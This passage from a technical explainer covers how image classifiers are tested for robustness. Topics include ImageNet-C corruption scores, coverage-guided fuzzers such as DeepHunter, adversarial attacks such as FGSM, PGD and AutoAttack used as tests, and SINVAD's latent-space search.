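| Glass blur | AlexNet | 70 | 80 | 85 | 90 | 95 | 420 |
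| Glass blur | New network | 54 | 67 | 77 | 87 | 93 | 378 |

The corruption error is 225/375 = 60% for fog and 378/420 = 90% for glass blur, so the mCE is 75%. The network gets an average of 60.3% of the images wrong over the ten conditions, so the mCE is not its error rate. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both mCE and average error, and notes that researchers have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, which makes small differences between papers hard to interpret.

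A network can also get a low mCE just by being more accurate in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore define a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing. Suppose AlexNet gets 45% of the clean images wrong and the new network 21%. Over five severities, fog adds 225 − 105 = 120 points to the new network's error and 375 − 225 = 150 to AlexNet's, a ratio of 80%. Glass blur adds 273 points to the new network's error and 195 to AlexNet's, a ratio of 140%. The relative mCE is the mean of these ratios, 110%. The new network makes fewer errors than AlexNet, but it loses more accuracy when the images are distorted.

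### Scores in 2019 and in recent work

Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks:

| Network | Error on clean images | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet, but its accuracy fell slightly more when images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two designs. DenseNet and ResNeXt, which combine features from more parts of the network, did better on both measures. DenseNet-121 was slightly less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images but more accurate on corrupted ones, a difference that would not have shown up on an ordinary test set.

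ImageNet-P, released with ImageNet-C, consists of short sequences in which a photograph changes slightly from frame to frame. It measures how often a model's prediction changes within a sequence, so it doesn't need correct labels. When the images changed gradually in scale, ResNet-18 predicted different labels for 15.6% of adjacent frame pairs.

These figures are old, and recent results are hard to compare with them. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still uses ImageNet-C, alongside newer suites that add ten more corruptions or imitate distortions in three dimensions. However, its classification tests use ImageNet-100, which has a hundred classes instead of a thousand. Researchers who study vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, often apply the scoring method to other tasks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 corruptions and divides each model's errors by those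 of a reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B had the lowest mCE on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images, at 62.9%. InternVL3.5-14B had the lowest on the harder MMMU-Pro, at 85.0%. Neither number can be compared with ResNet-50's 76.7%, because the images, the tasks and the reference model all differ. *VLM-RobustBench* also finds that models with high accuracy on clean images tend to have a lower mCE, so the measure still has its old weakness.

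Newer models still have trouble with the same distortions. The *SwordBench* tests included CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Its accuracy dropped visibly starting at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation of 84 CLIP models in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected how well they handled blur.

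### DeepTest on driving images

DeepTest (2018), described in Guo and colleagues' 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, was an early tool that combined everyday distortions with neuron coverage. It alters images from a car's camera by changing the brightness or contrast, by blurring, moving, scaling, shearing or rotating them, and by adding fog or rain. Its greedy search applies two randomly chosen changes to a seed image. If the result raises coverage, DeepTest becomes more likely to pick those changes again.

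A steering network outputs an angle, which shifts slightly after almost any change to the image. DeepTest therefore allows the squared error on an altered image to be up to λ times the mean squared error on the originals, where the tester chooses λ. If the mean squared error on the originals is 4 squared degrees and λ is 3, the limit is 12 squared degrees, so DeepTest reports a failure when the angle is wrong by more than about 3.5 degrees. With a larger λ, DeepTest raises fewer false alarms but misses more real errors.

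### DeepHunter's fuzzing loop

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *DeepHunter*, built a more general tool for image classifiers. It has eight transformations. Four change pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four are affine, which means that they move the pixels (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation). The tool starts with seed images that the network classifies correctly, sorts them into batches, and repeats these steps:

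1. It chooses a batch, favouring those it has used least. A new batch has a selection probability of 1, which falls with each use to a fixed minimum.
2. It samples images from the batch and gives more attempts to those that have changed little so far, since they have more room for change.
3. It applies a random transformation at a random strength.
4. It checks the result against limits on the changed pixels. If the image exceeds them, the tool tries another transformation, up to a set number of attempts.
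5. It runs the network. If the predicted label has changed, it saves the image as a failure and doesn't alter it again.
6. It puts the remaining altered images into a new batch and measures their coverage. A batch that adds coverage joins the pool, and the tool discards the others.

The transformations need no gradients, but the tool has to read the neurons' outputs to measure coverage, so it isn't a black-box method.

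The limits in step 4 depend on two settings, α and β, both between 0 and 1. If the share of changed pixels is below α, those pixels may change by any amount. Otherwise, every pixel must change by less than β × 255 grey levels. For example, with α = 0.02 and β = 0.2, up to 15 of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels can take any value, or all of them can change by up to 50 levels. These limits are only a rough guard against changing which digit people see. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing just 20 pixels, so 15 well-placed pixels might also be enough.

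DeepHunter compares each new image with the seed, not with the image from the previous round. If it brightens a digit by 20 levels per round, the image passes the check after two rounds, when it is 40 levels brighter than the seed, and fails after the third, at 60. If DeepHunter compared each image with the previous one, every round would pass until the digit was white.

This method doesn't work for rotation and other geometric changes. Moving a digit two pixels to the left switches many pixels between black and white, but the digit remains just as readable. After an affine change, DeepHunter therefore applies the same change to the seed and uses the result as the reference for later comparisons, so that corresponding pixels line up again. But if it updated the reference after every rotation, the total angle would have no limit. Twelve rotations of 15 degrees would turn a 6 into a 9 without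 exceeding the pixel limits. Xie and colleagues therefore allow only one affine change in an image's whole history, within a conservative range, and assume that this change preserves the label. After that, DeepHunter can change only pixel values.

### Finer measures of coverage

DeepHunter can use plain neuron coverage or one of several finer criteria. The previous section described neuron coverage and the 2020 criticism of it. Most of the finer criteria start from the lowest and highest outputs each neuron produced on the training images.

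- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's training range into k equal sections and reports the share of sections that the test images reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts the two regions outside that range, below the lowest training output and above the highest, and reports the share reached.
- Strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper region.
- Top-k neuron coverage is the share of neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test image.

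Suppose a neuron's outputs ranged from 0 to 2 on the training images, and four test images produce outputs of 0.3, 0.4, 1.9 and 2.6. With k = 4, the first three outputs fall in two of the four sections. The output of 2.6 falls in the upper boundary region, and none falls in the lower one.

A modified version of DeepHunter, described below, uses surprise coverage, which isn't among the tool's original criteria. Each test image gets a score for how much the network's internal response to it differs from the responses to the training images. The range of scores is divided into equal intervals, and surprise coverage is the share of intervals that contain at least one test image.

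Xie and colleagues ran DeepHunter on seven networks for 24 hours with each of its original criteria. Average k-multisection coverage rose from 29% to 76% and boundary coverage from 0.4% to 11%, but plain neuron coverage rose only from 28% to 34%. On one network for CIFAR-10 photographs, plain neuron coverage stopped rising after 24 batches. The tool then discarded every new batch and returned to the old ones, so changes no longer accumulated. With this criterion, it found no failures on that network, compared with thousands under each of the others. This is evidence that keeping altered images for further changes helps, but it doesn't show that coverage is the best way to choose them, because Xie and colleagues did not compare it with keeping images at random. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured DeepHunter's failure rates,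 which a later section covers.

The altered images also separated good networks from slightly worse ones. Xie and colleagues took versions of a digit-recognition network from an early, a middle and the final stage of training. The early and middle versions scored 98.3% and 98.9% on ordinary test images, but 88.4% and 96.9% on images that DeepHunter generated with boundary coverage. The comparison somewhat favours the middle version, because Xie and colleagues used only images that the final version got right, and a version closer to the end of training is more likely to agree with it.

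### Which settings repay their cost

No coverage criterion in Guo and colleagues' survey does well at everything. They cite experiments in which surprise coverage rose with the share of error-causing images in a test set, while criteria based on single neurons did not. When the test set included more classes, plain and k-multisection coverage rose, but surprise coverage hardly changed. A tester looking for failures would therefore choose different criteria from one looking for variety. Measuring coverage also takes a lot of computation, because most implementations recompute it from scratch whenever a new image arrives.

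*FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) measured this overhead with a modified version of DeepHunter. It tested seven coverage criteria with three seed-selection methods on four datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, German traffic signs, and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. Each of the 84 configurations ran for 15,000 rounds.

The cheapest criterion was latent space class dispersion, or LSCD. It takes the network's representation of an image in the final layer and measures its distance from the average representation of training images in the same class. Vekariya and colleagues report these running times:

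| Criterion | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LSCD | 112 minutes | 126 minutes |
| Plain neuron coverage | 184 minutes | 40 hours |
| k-multisection coverage | not stated | 6.5 days |

Measuring k-multisection coverage is slow because it requires tracking 1,500 sections for every neuron, or 18 million sections for a network with 12,000 neurons. The extra time brought almost no benefit. On CIFAR-100, the search guided by k-multisection coverage reached 75.8% on that measure, while the search guided by LSCD reached 79.8%. Two versions of surprise coverage were nearly as fast as LSCD. A third was slower because it searches for the nearest training image each time.

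The choice of seeds mattered more than the choice of criterion. TensorFuzz, an earlier tool, mostly selects recently added images, and only 7% of the available seeds led to a failure. With DeepHunter's method, the share was 65%. Vekariya and colleagues raised it to 78% by switching seeds after the tool had altered a seed's descendants about 100 times. The gain was 18 percentage points on traffic signs but less than one on house numbers. Varying the limit on alterations between 50 and 250 changed the share by about one point.

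DeepHunter then retrained each network on the failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with the others. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, with little difference between criteria. The improvement looks larger than it is, partly because the starting accuracy was bound to be low when only images the network misclassified were collected. The test images also came from the same pool of seeds and the same kinds of distortion as the retraining images. The networks had learned to handle those distortions, but the experiment didn't test them on new ones, which the rules of ImageNet-C require.

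Accuracy on the original test images fell by two to three points for traffic signs and changed by less than a point for both kinds of digits. These small losses are weaker evidence than they seem, because only images that the network previously classified correctly can add to the loss. Those images were the seeds, so the network had just trained on altered copies of many of them. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by about 3.5 points. Repeated seeds can't directly explain this gain, because it required the network to correctly classify some images it had previously misclassified, and none of those had been seeds.

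Retraining lowered accuracy on the original images when the failures came from few seeds. With TensorFuzz's method, it fell by 21 points on average and by 43 on CIFAR-100. Guo and colleagues cite a related result, that fine-tuning on many near-duplicate failures produced by generators made the model more fragile.

Two features of the experiment limit what a tester can conclude from it. Vekariya and colleagues dropped DeepHunter's pixel limits because fog and rain change too much of an image to pass them, so some of their 1.5 million failures may be images that people can't read. All 84 configurations used some form of coverage, and seven quite different criteria led to nearly the same result, so a search without coverage might have done as well.

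### An error rate over stated conditions

ImageNet-C can show, for example, that a network misclassifies 45% of photographs in fog of severity 3. Every network is tested on the same images, and all of them count towards the error rate, whether the network classifies them correctly or not. With 50,000 photographs in each condition, the sampling error is less than half a percentage point.

A count of failures from a guided search doesn't have this meaning. In the experiments of Vekariya and colleagues, the same number of rounds produced about 163,000 failures on handwritten digits and 923,000 on CIFAR-100. This doesn't mean the CIFAR-100 network is nearly six times as likely to be wrong, because the tool chose what to alter next based on earlier results and altered some seeds many more times than others. Dividing the failures by the number of attempts would give the success rate of that search,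 which would change with a different criterion or a longer run.

The error rate on ImageNet-C still differs from the error rate in use, because the benchmark weights all corruptions equally, however common they are in practice. A tester who knows how common each condition is can adjust for this. For example, if a roadside camera's classifier is wrong on 10% of clear images and 50% of foggy ones, and there is fog 4% of the time, the expected error rate is 0.96 × 10% + 0.04 × 50% = 11.6%. This assumes that the artificial fog is as hard for the classifier as real fog.

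A guided search is better suited to testing combinations of distortions. ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, so it has no image that is both blurred and dark. Covering every pair of its corruptions at every severity would take 2,625 conditions and 131 million images. DeepHunter can reach such combinations, and longer ones, by further distorting the images it keeps. It doesn't have to cover them all to be useful, because a single readable image that the network gets wrong is enough to show a fault.

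## Adversarial attacks used as tests

DeepHunter picks a blur or a rotation at random and checks the classifier's output. An adversarial attack instead uses the classifier to calculate which small change to an image is most likely to cause an error. The resulting adversarial image differs very little from one that the classifier labels correctly, but the classifier mislabels it. Researchers developed these attacks to study the weaknesses of neural networks, and software testers now use them to generate tests. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) counts each misclassified adversarial image as evidence of a fault, and ranks the images so that testers can first run those most likely to reveal faults.

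### Perturbation budgets

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the usual definition. Suppose a classifier g correctly assigns an image x to class c. Another image z is adversarial if it meets three conditions:

- argmax_k g_k(z) ≠ c
- d(x, z) ≤ ε
- every pixel of z lies between 0 and 1

Here g_k(z) is the score for class k, so the top line means that the highest-scoring class is wrong. The distance between the two images is d(x, z), and ε is the perturbation budget. None of the conditions depends on what people see in z.

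Attacks mostly use one of two distances. With δ for the change, z − x, and δ_i for the change to pixel i:

‖δ‖∞ = max_i |δ_i|

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ_i δ_i²)

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, while the L2 norm combines the changes to all pixels. If every pixel in a 784-pixel image of a digit changes by 0.01, the L∞ norm is 0.01 and the L2 norm is 0.01 × √784 = 0.28. If only one pixel changes, by 0.28, the L2 norm is the same but the L∞ norm is 28 times larger. A limit on the L∞ norm therefore allows faint changes across the whole image, while a limit on the L2 norm also allows a strong change to one pixel.

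The most common perturbation limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers also use an L2 norm of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and an L∞ norm of 4/255 for ImageNet. For MNIST they allow an L∞ norm of 0.3, because its pixels are nearly all black or white and the digits remain readable after much larger changes.

### The fast gradient sign method

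Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived a very cheap attack from a linear model. Imagine a classifier that multiplies each pixel of a digit by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "5" if the total is positive. With w for the weights and η for a change to the image x, the new score is:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The attacker wants to make w·η as negative as possible without changing any pixel by more than ε. The best way is to subtract ε from every pixel with a positive weight and add ε to every pixel with a negative weight, so η = −ε·sign(w). Each pixel then lowers the score by ε times the absolute value of its weight. With n pixels and an average absolute weight of m, the score falls by ε·m·n.

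For 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score falls by 0.01 × 0.1 × 784 = 0.784. A digit with a score of 0.5 would drop to about −0.28 and no longer be classified as a 5, although no pixel has changed by more than about two and a half grey levels. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all the weights have size 0.1 and each pixel randomly moves up or down by 0.01, the typical shift is only 0.01 × 0.1 × √784 = 0.028. The gap is wider for larger images, because the attacker's shift grows with the number of pixels and the random shift grows only with its square root.

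A neural network isn't linear, but its gradient describes how it would respond to very small changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) puts the gradient in place of the weights:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct label y, and θ stands for the network's weights. The attack computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

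*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015) took the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation. Many networks consist of many linear pieces joined together, and the explanation requires an image and its FGSM version to lie on the same piece. The paper found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network's response was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. FGSM still works, but the gradient at the original image predicts the network's response poorly after a large step.

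### Projected gradient descent

An attacker can deal with this by taking smaller steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual way to test robustness:

x^(t+1) = Π(x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x^t, y)))

The attack often starts from a random point within the budget. At each step, it moves every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then returns any pixel that has gone too far to the nearest permitted value. If a pixel starts at level 100, the budget is 8 levels and α is 2, four steps upwards bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection puts it back at 108. The pixel can still come down later if the gradient changes sign. For an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole change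 until its norm is within the budget.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but the final losses were very similar. The researchers conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better.

They also used PGD for training. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on attacked images:

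min_θ E[max_δ J(θ, x + δ, y)]

The inner maximum is the attack, limited to changes δ within the budget, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. Nearly all of the most robust networks today are trained with some form of this method.

### AutoAttack and what robust accuracy measures

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) defines robust accuracy as the share of test images for which no change within the budget makes the classifier wrong. Images that it misclassifies without any change also count against it. If a network gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and an attack then fools it on 2,000 of those, its measured robust accuracy is 70%. This is only an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on more images. A weak attack can therefore make a network look more robust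 than it is.

Croce and Hein found two main reasons why PGD can fail. Its fixed step size can be too large or too small for a particular network, and the gradient of the usual loss can become zero. For example, suppose a network gives the correct class a raw score of 200 and the only other class a score of 0. A computer rounds the resulting probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing both scores by 100 gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and a usable gradient, without changing any of the network's answers.

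Croce and Hein replaced the loss with a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(s_y − max_{i≠y} s_i) / (s_(1) − s_(3))

Here s_y is the raw score of the correct class, and s_(1) and s_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. They combined four attacks into one tool, AutoAttack:

- a version of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best image so far
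- the same algorithm with a variant of the new ratio, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses only the classifier's scores

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, because a defence can block one attack completely and leave the network open to another. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 79.28% on clean images and a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB did not reduce its accuracy at all, but Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%.

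Croce and Hein re-tested 49 networks with AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy below the published figure for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them, and one MNIST network's accuracy fell from 64.25% to zero. Because AutoAttack has no settings to tune for each network, different researchers can get comparable results with it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks, adopted it as its standard test. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, in case new defences become too specialised in resisting AutoAttack.

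Mathematical proofs can supply a lower bound on robust accuracy. For one MNIST network in Croce and Hein's study, an existing proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so the true figure lies between them. Provable defences were not yet competitive on CIFAR-10 at large perturbation budgets.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Networks without adversarial training still have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that classified 94.78% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0% under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

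Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with the best ordinary networks for the same images. These are the results for the most robust network on each test:

| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
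| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these results do not cover methods from the past two years. The top four networks all use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) includes an adaptive attack that tries to get round this suppression. On a smaller network, this attack lowered accuracy further than ordinary PGD did, although most of the benefit of MeanSparse remained. The accuracy figures for these four networks are therefore still upper bounds.

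Progress on the main CIFAR-10 test was faster before 2024. Mądry and colleagues reported 46% in 2017, and the best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 study reached 59.53%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised the record to 73.71% by training on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. They predicted that larger networks and more data would raise the figure to about 90% at most, and that reaching 90% with the methods of the time would take 25,000 graphics processors about 3,000 years.

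### AdvGAN and DeepFault

PGD has to compute dozens of gradients for every new image. AdvGAN, a test generator that Mzoughi and colleagues describe, trains a network to do this work in advance. The network takes an image as input and produces a perturbation, which AdvGAN adds to the image. Training combines three aims:

- The classifier should mislabel the result.
- A discriminator, as in other GANs, should be unable to tell it from a real image.
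- The result should look similar to the original.

After training, AdvGAN needs only one pass through its network per image and no gradients from the classifier, so it is well suited to producing large numbers of tests. Mzoughi and colleagues class it as a black-box tool. But the network applies what it learned from other images and doesn't search for the worst change to each new one. PGD might still fool a classifier that AdvGAN doesn't, so a classifier's low failure rate on AdvGAN's images is weak evidence of robustness.

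DeepFault is a white-box tool that borrows a method for locating bugs in ordinary programs, where a line that runs mostly in failing tests is a likely culprit. DeepFault treats neurons like lines of code. It records which neurons are active when the classifier gets an image right and when it gets one wrong, and gives each neuron a suspiciousness score. One of its three formulas, Tarantula, is:

suspiciousness = F / (F + P)

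DeepFault can score how suspicious a neuron is as F / (F + P), where F is the share of misclassified images that activate the neuron and P is the share of correctly classified images that do. A neuron that is active for 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers scores 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89. A neuron that is active equally often for both scores 0.5. DeepFault then perturbs new images, within an L∞ limit, to make the most suspicious neurons as active as possible.

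DeepXplore targets neurons that no test has activated, whereas DeepFault targets those active during past errors. DeepFault makes more direct use of what the tester already knows, but a high score doesn't prove that a neuron causes errors. If a classifier often misreads 8s, any neuron that responds to 8s will look suspicious, including those that help it get other 8s right. Activating such a neuron could also give the image some features of an 8, which would repeat the problem that Harel-Canada and colleagues found with neuron coverage. A later section compares the failure rates of AdvGAN and DeepFault.

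### Security testing or functional testing

Functional testing checks whether software works under the conditions it was built for, while security testing checks whether someone can deliberately make it fail. Riccio and Tonella argue that generators that perturb pixels are more relevant to security testing, because they imitate the images a malicious attacker would make, and a camera would rarely produce similar images unless it malfunctioned.

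There is good evidence that adversarial changes seldom arise by chance. In the linear example, random noise shifted the score only 1/28 as much as the attack did. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar difference in a real network. Adversarial training reduced its error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but training with random noise of the same size per pixel reduced it only to 86.2%. Robust accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a network performs in normal use. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues tested classified nearly 95% of clean images correctly but had a robust accuracy of zero.

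Rahman and Eisty mention self-driving car accidents as a possible result of adversarial images. But Mzoughi and colleagues cite a fatal crash that involved no attacker, in which a Tesla failed to detect a white truck because the sky was bright. Distorting the brightness and contrast of test images matches that failure more closely than an adversarial attack does.

Training a network to fix adversarial failures can also make it less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that adversarially trained networks for CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. The most robust one misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. The retraining experiments of Yan and colleagues showed that adversarial training also doesn't protect against every other kind of failure.

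Attacks are useful in functional testing partly because they test an exact property. With a budget of 8 levels, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values, which gives around 10^3780 possible images around each seed, too many for any random sample to cover. If the classifier misclassifies none of these images, then camera noise or rounding errors within the budget can't cause a misclassification either. In practice, an attack can't prove that the classifier has this property, but finding a single misclassified image disproves it.

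Attacks may also reveal that a classifier relies on features that people don't see. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial weakness comes from features that do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Suppose that in the 784-pixel example, each pixel in pictures of cats is on average 0.01 brighter or darker than usual, according to a fixed pattern, and pictures of dogs have the opposite pattern. Each pixel also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.1, which hides the pattern from people. A classifier whose weights have size 0.1 and follow the cat pattern adds up these differences. Its scores average 0.784 for cats and −0.784 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.28, so it is right about 99.7% of the time. If an attacker moves every pixel by 0.02 against the pattern for the picture's class, the averages swap and the classifier is wrong about 99.7% of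 the time.

To test their argument, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images until a network mistook them for another class, then relabelled each one with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a second network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance. It must have learned from patterns in the alterations that also occur in normal pictures of each class. Results from Goodfellow and colleagues support the same conclusion. They trained a simple linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, although the pattern of the changes didn't resemble the difference between a 3 and a 7.

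Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They altered random static until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they estimated that such images can vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with around 20 for real photographs of one class. The images that the network classifies as cats therefore span almost the whole space, and any picture of a dog lies close to one of them. Among 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy. This is a correlation and doesn't exclude the account based on fragile features. Under either explanation, the network's learned criteria for "cat" differ from people's, which is a fault even if no attacker exploits it.

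An adversarial image that people still label as before exposes a real failure, but it doesn't show that such failures are common in use, because the attack selected it from a vast number of alternatives. How much these failures matter depends on the system. A content filter needs to resist attacks in normal use, because its users may have a reason to evade it. For a classifier that sorts parts in a closed factory, a few points of clean accuracy probably matter more than high robust accuracy.

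### Small changes and changed labels

These tests assume that the correct label stays the same after the image is altered, but keeping the norm of the change small doesn't guarantee that. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images on which their record-setting network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts images, labelled each altered image. The researchers kept an image if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. This ruled out 727 images, or 28% of the apparent failures. In one of them, originally a picture of a horse, people no longer saw a horse after each colour value had changed by at most 8 levels.

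For 39% of the 727 images that Bartoldson and colleagues call invalid, most of the people agreed with the network's wrong answer, so these were mostly valid pictures of another class. The rest were mainly too ambiguous to label. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The share of invalid images would probably be lower for an ordinary network. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily, while attacks on ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look.

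Limiting the norm of a perturbation doesn't guarantee that the image keeps its correct label, because the norm doesn't depend on how the changes are arranged. Scattered noise that changes pixels by eight intensity levels has the same L∞ norm as faint antlers drawn with changes of the same size, but only the antlers could turn a blurry horse into a deer. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a few faint strokes can be enough.

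A small norm isn't necessary either. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) covered photographs with semi-transparent patterns of coloured shapes and didn't limit the size of the change. At the strongest setting in their human test, the pattern was about half opaque and could move a colour value by up to 128 levels, 16 times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Six people sorted the photographs into ten classes, with 25 photographs for each strength of pattern, and were right more than 93% of the time at every strength. Even the faintest pattern often made most of the five models tested on the same task much less accurate. The exception was a network the researchers had fine-tuned on similar patterns.

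A test generator that accepted all failures within 8/255 and no others would keep the horse image that no longer looks like a horse and reject the photographs that people could still recognise under the coloured shapes.

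## SINVAD and DeepJanus, two search-based methods

In the previous section, a picture of a horse no longer matched its label even though each colour value had changed by at most 8 levels. Limiting pixel changes therefore doesn't guarantee that the label stays correct. A tester can instead restrict the search to images that resemble real ones and allow larger changes. SINVAD does this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which generates every image the search tries. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing and moves the points that define its curves. Both methods look for images near the border where the classifier's answer changes.

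### One cycle of SINVAD

*SINVAD* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020) illustrates the advantage of a latent space by mixing two digits. Averaging their pixels gives two faint digits on top of each other, but averaging their latent vectors and decoding the result usually gives a single digit with a shape between the two. Random changes to a latent vector therefore tend to produce something that looks like handwriting, while random changes to pixels produce noise.

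SINVAD encodes a seed image, changes its latent vector and runs the classifier on the decoded result. It keeps or discards the change based on a score. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) lists two kinds of guidance for SINVAD: the classifier's confidence scores and surprise. The following invented example uses confidence scores, with a seed image of a 5 and a latent vector of only four numbers. The margin is the score for "5" minus the score for "6", the next most likely digit.

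| Change | Latent vector | "5" | "6" | Margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (seed) | (0.5, −1.2, 0.3, 0.8) | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.84 | start |
| Add 0.7 to the third number | (0.5, −1.2, 1.0, 0.8) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.45 | keep |
| Subtract 0.4 from the fourth | (0.5, −1.2, 1.0, 0.4) | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.63 | discard |
| Subtract 0.9 from the first | (−0.4, −1.2, 1.0, 0.8) | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.11 | keep (misclassified) |

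This procedure is called hill climbing. Kang and colleagues applied it to surprise, the measure used in surprise coverage, described earlier. The tester sets a target value, and SINVAD keeps a change if it brings the image's surprise closer to the target. With a target of 100, it would accept a change from 60 to 75 and reject one from 75 to 130.

To find misclassified images, they used a genetic algorithm with a different score, which it tries to minimise:

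f(i) = ∞ if the predicted class is the same as for the seed i₀

f(i) = |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise

E is the VAE's encoder, so the second line measures how far the image has moved from the seed in the latent space. In the table, the final vector differs from the seed by −0.9 and 0.7, a distance of √(0.81 + 0.49) = 1.14. If the vector (−0.2, −1.2, 0.8, 0.8) also decodes to an image that the classifier labels a 6, the algorithm ranks it higher because its distance is only 0.86.

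This score is infinite for every image that keeps its class, so the algorithm can't use it to find which of them is closest to an error. The first generation therefore has to include some misclassified images. The algorithm creates that generation by adding random noise to every number in the seed's vector. It then works back towards the seed by resetting some numbers to their original values and shrinking the noise by 30% whenever a generation brings no improvement. The genetic algorithm described in the first section doubles the noise instead, because it is still searching for an error.

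### Images that confuse people too

The original experiments used MNIST digits and photographs of house numbers. For the digits, the VAE had a latent vector of 400 numbers, about half the number of pixels in the image. When Kang and colleagues searched for digits with a given surprise, changing the pixels produced static, while changing the latent vector produced something like a digit. Both images scored equally well, and the researchers judged by eye what they looked like.

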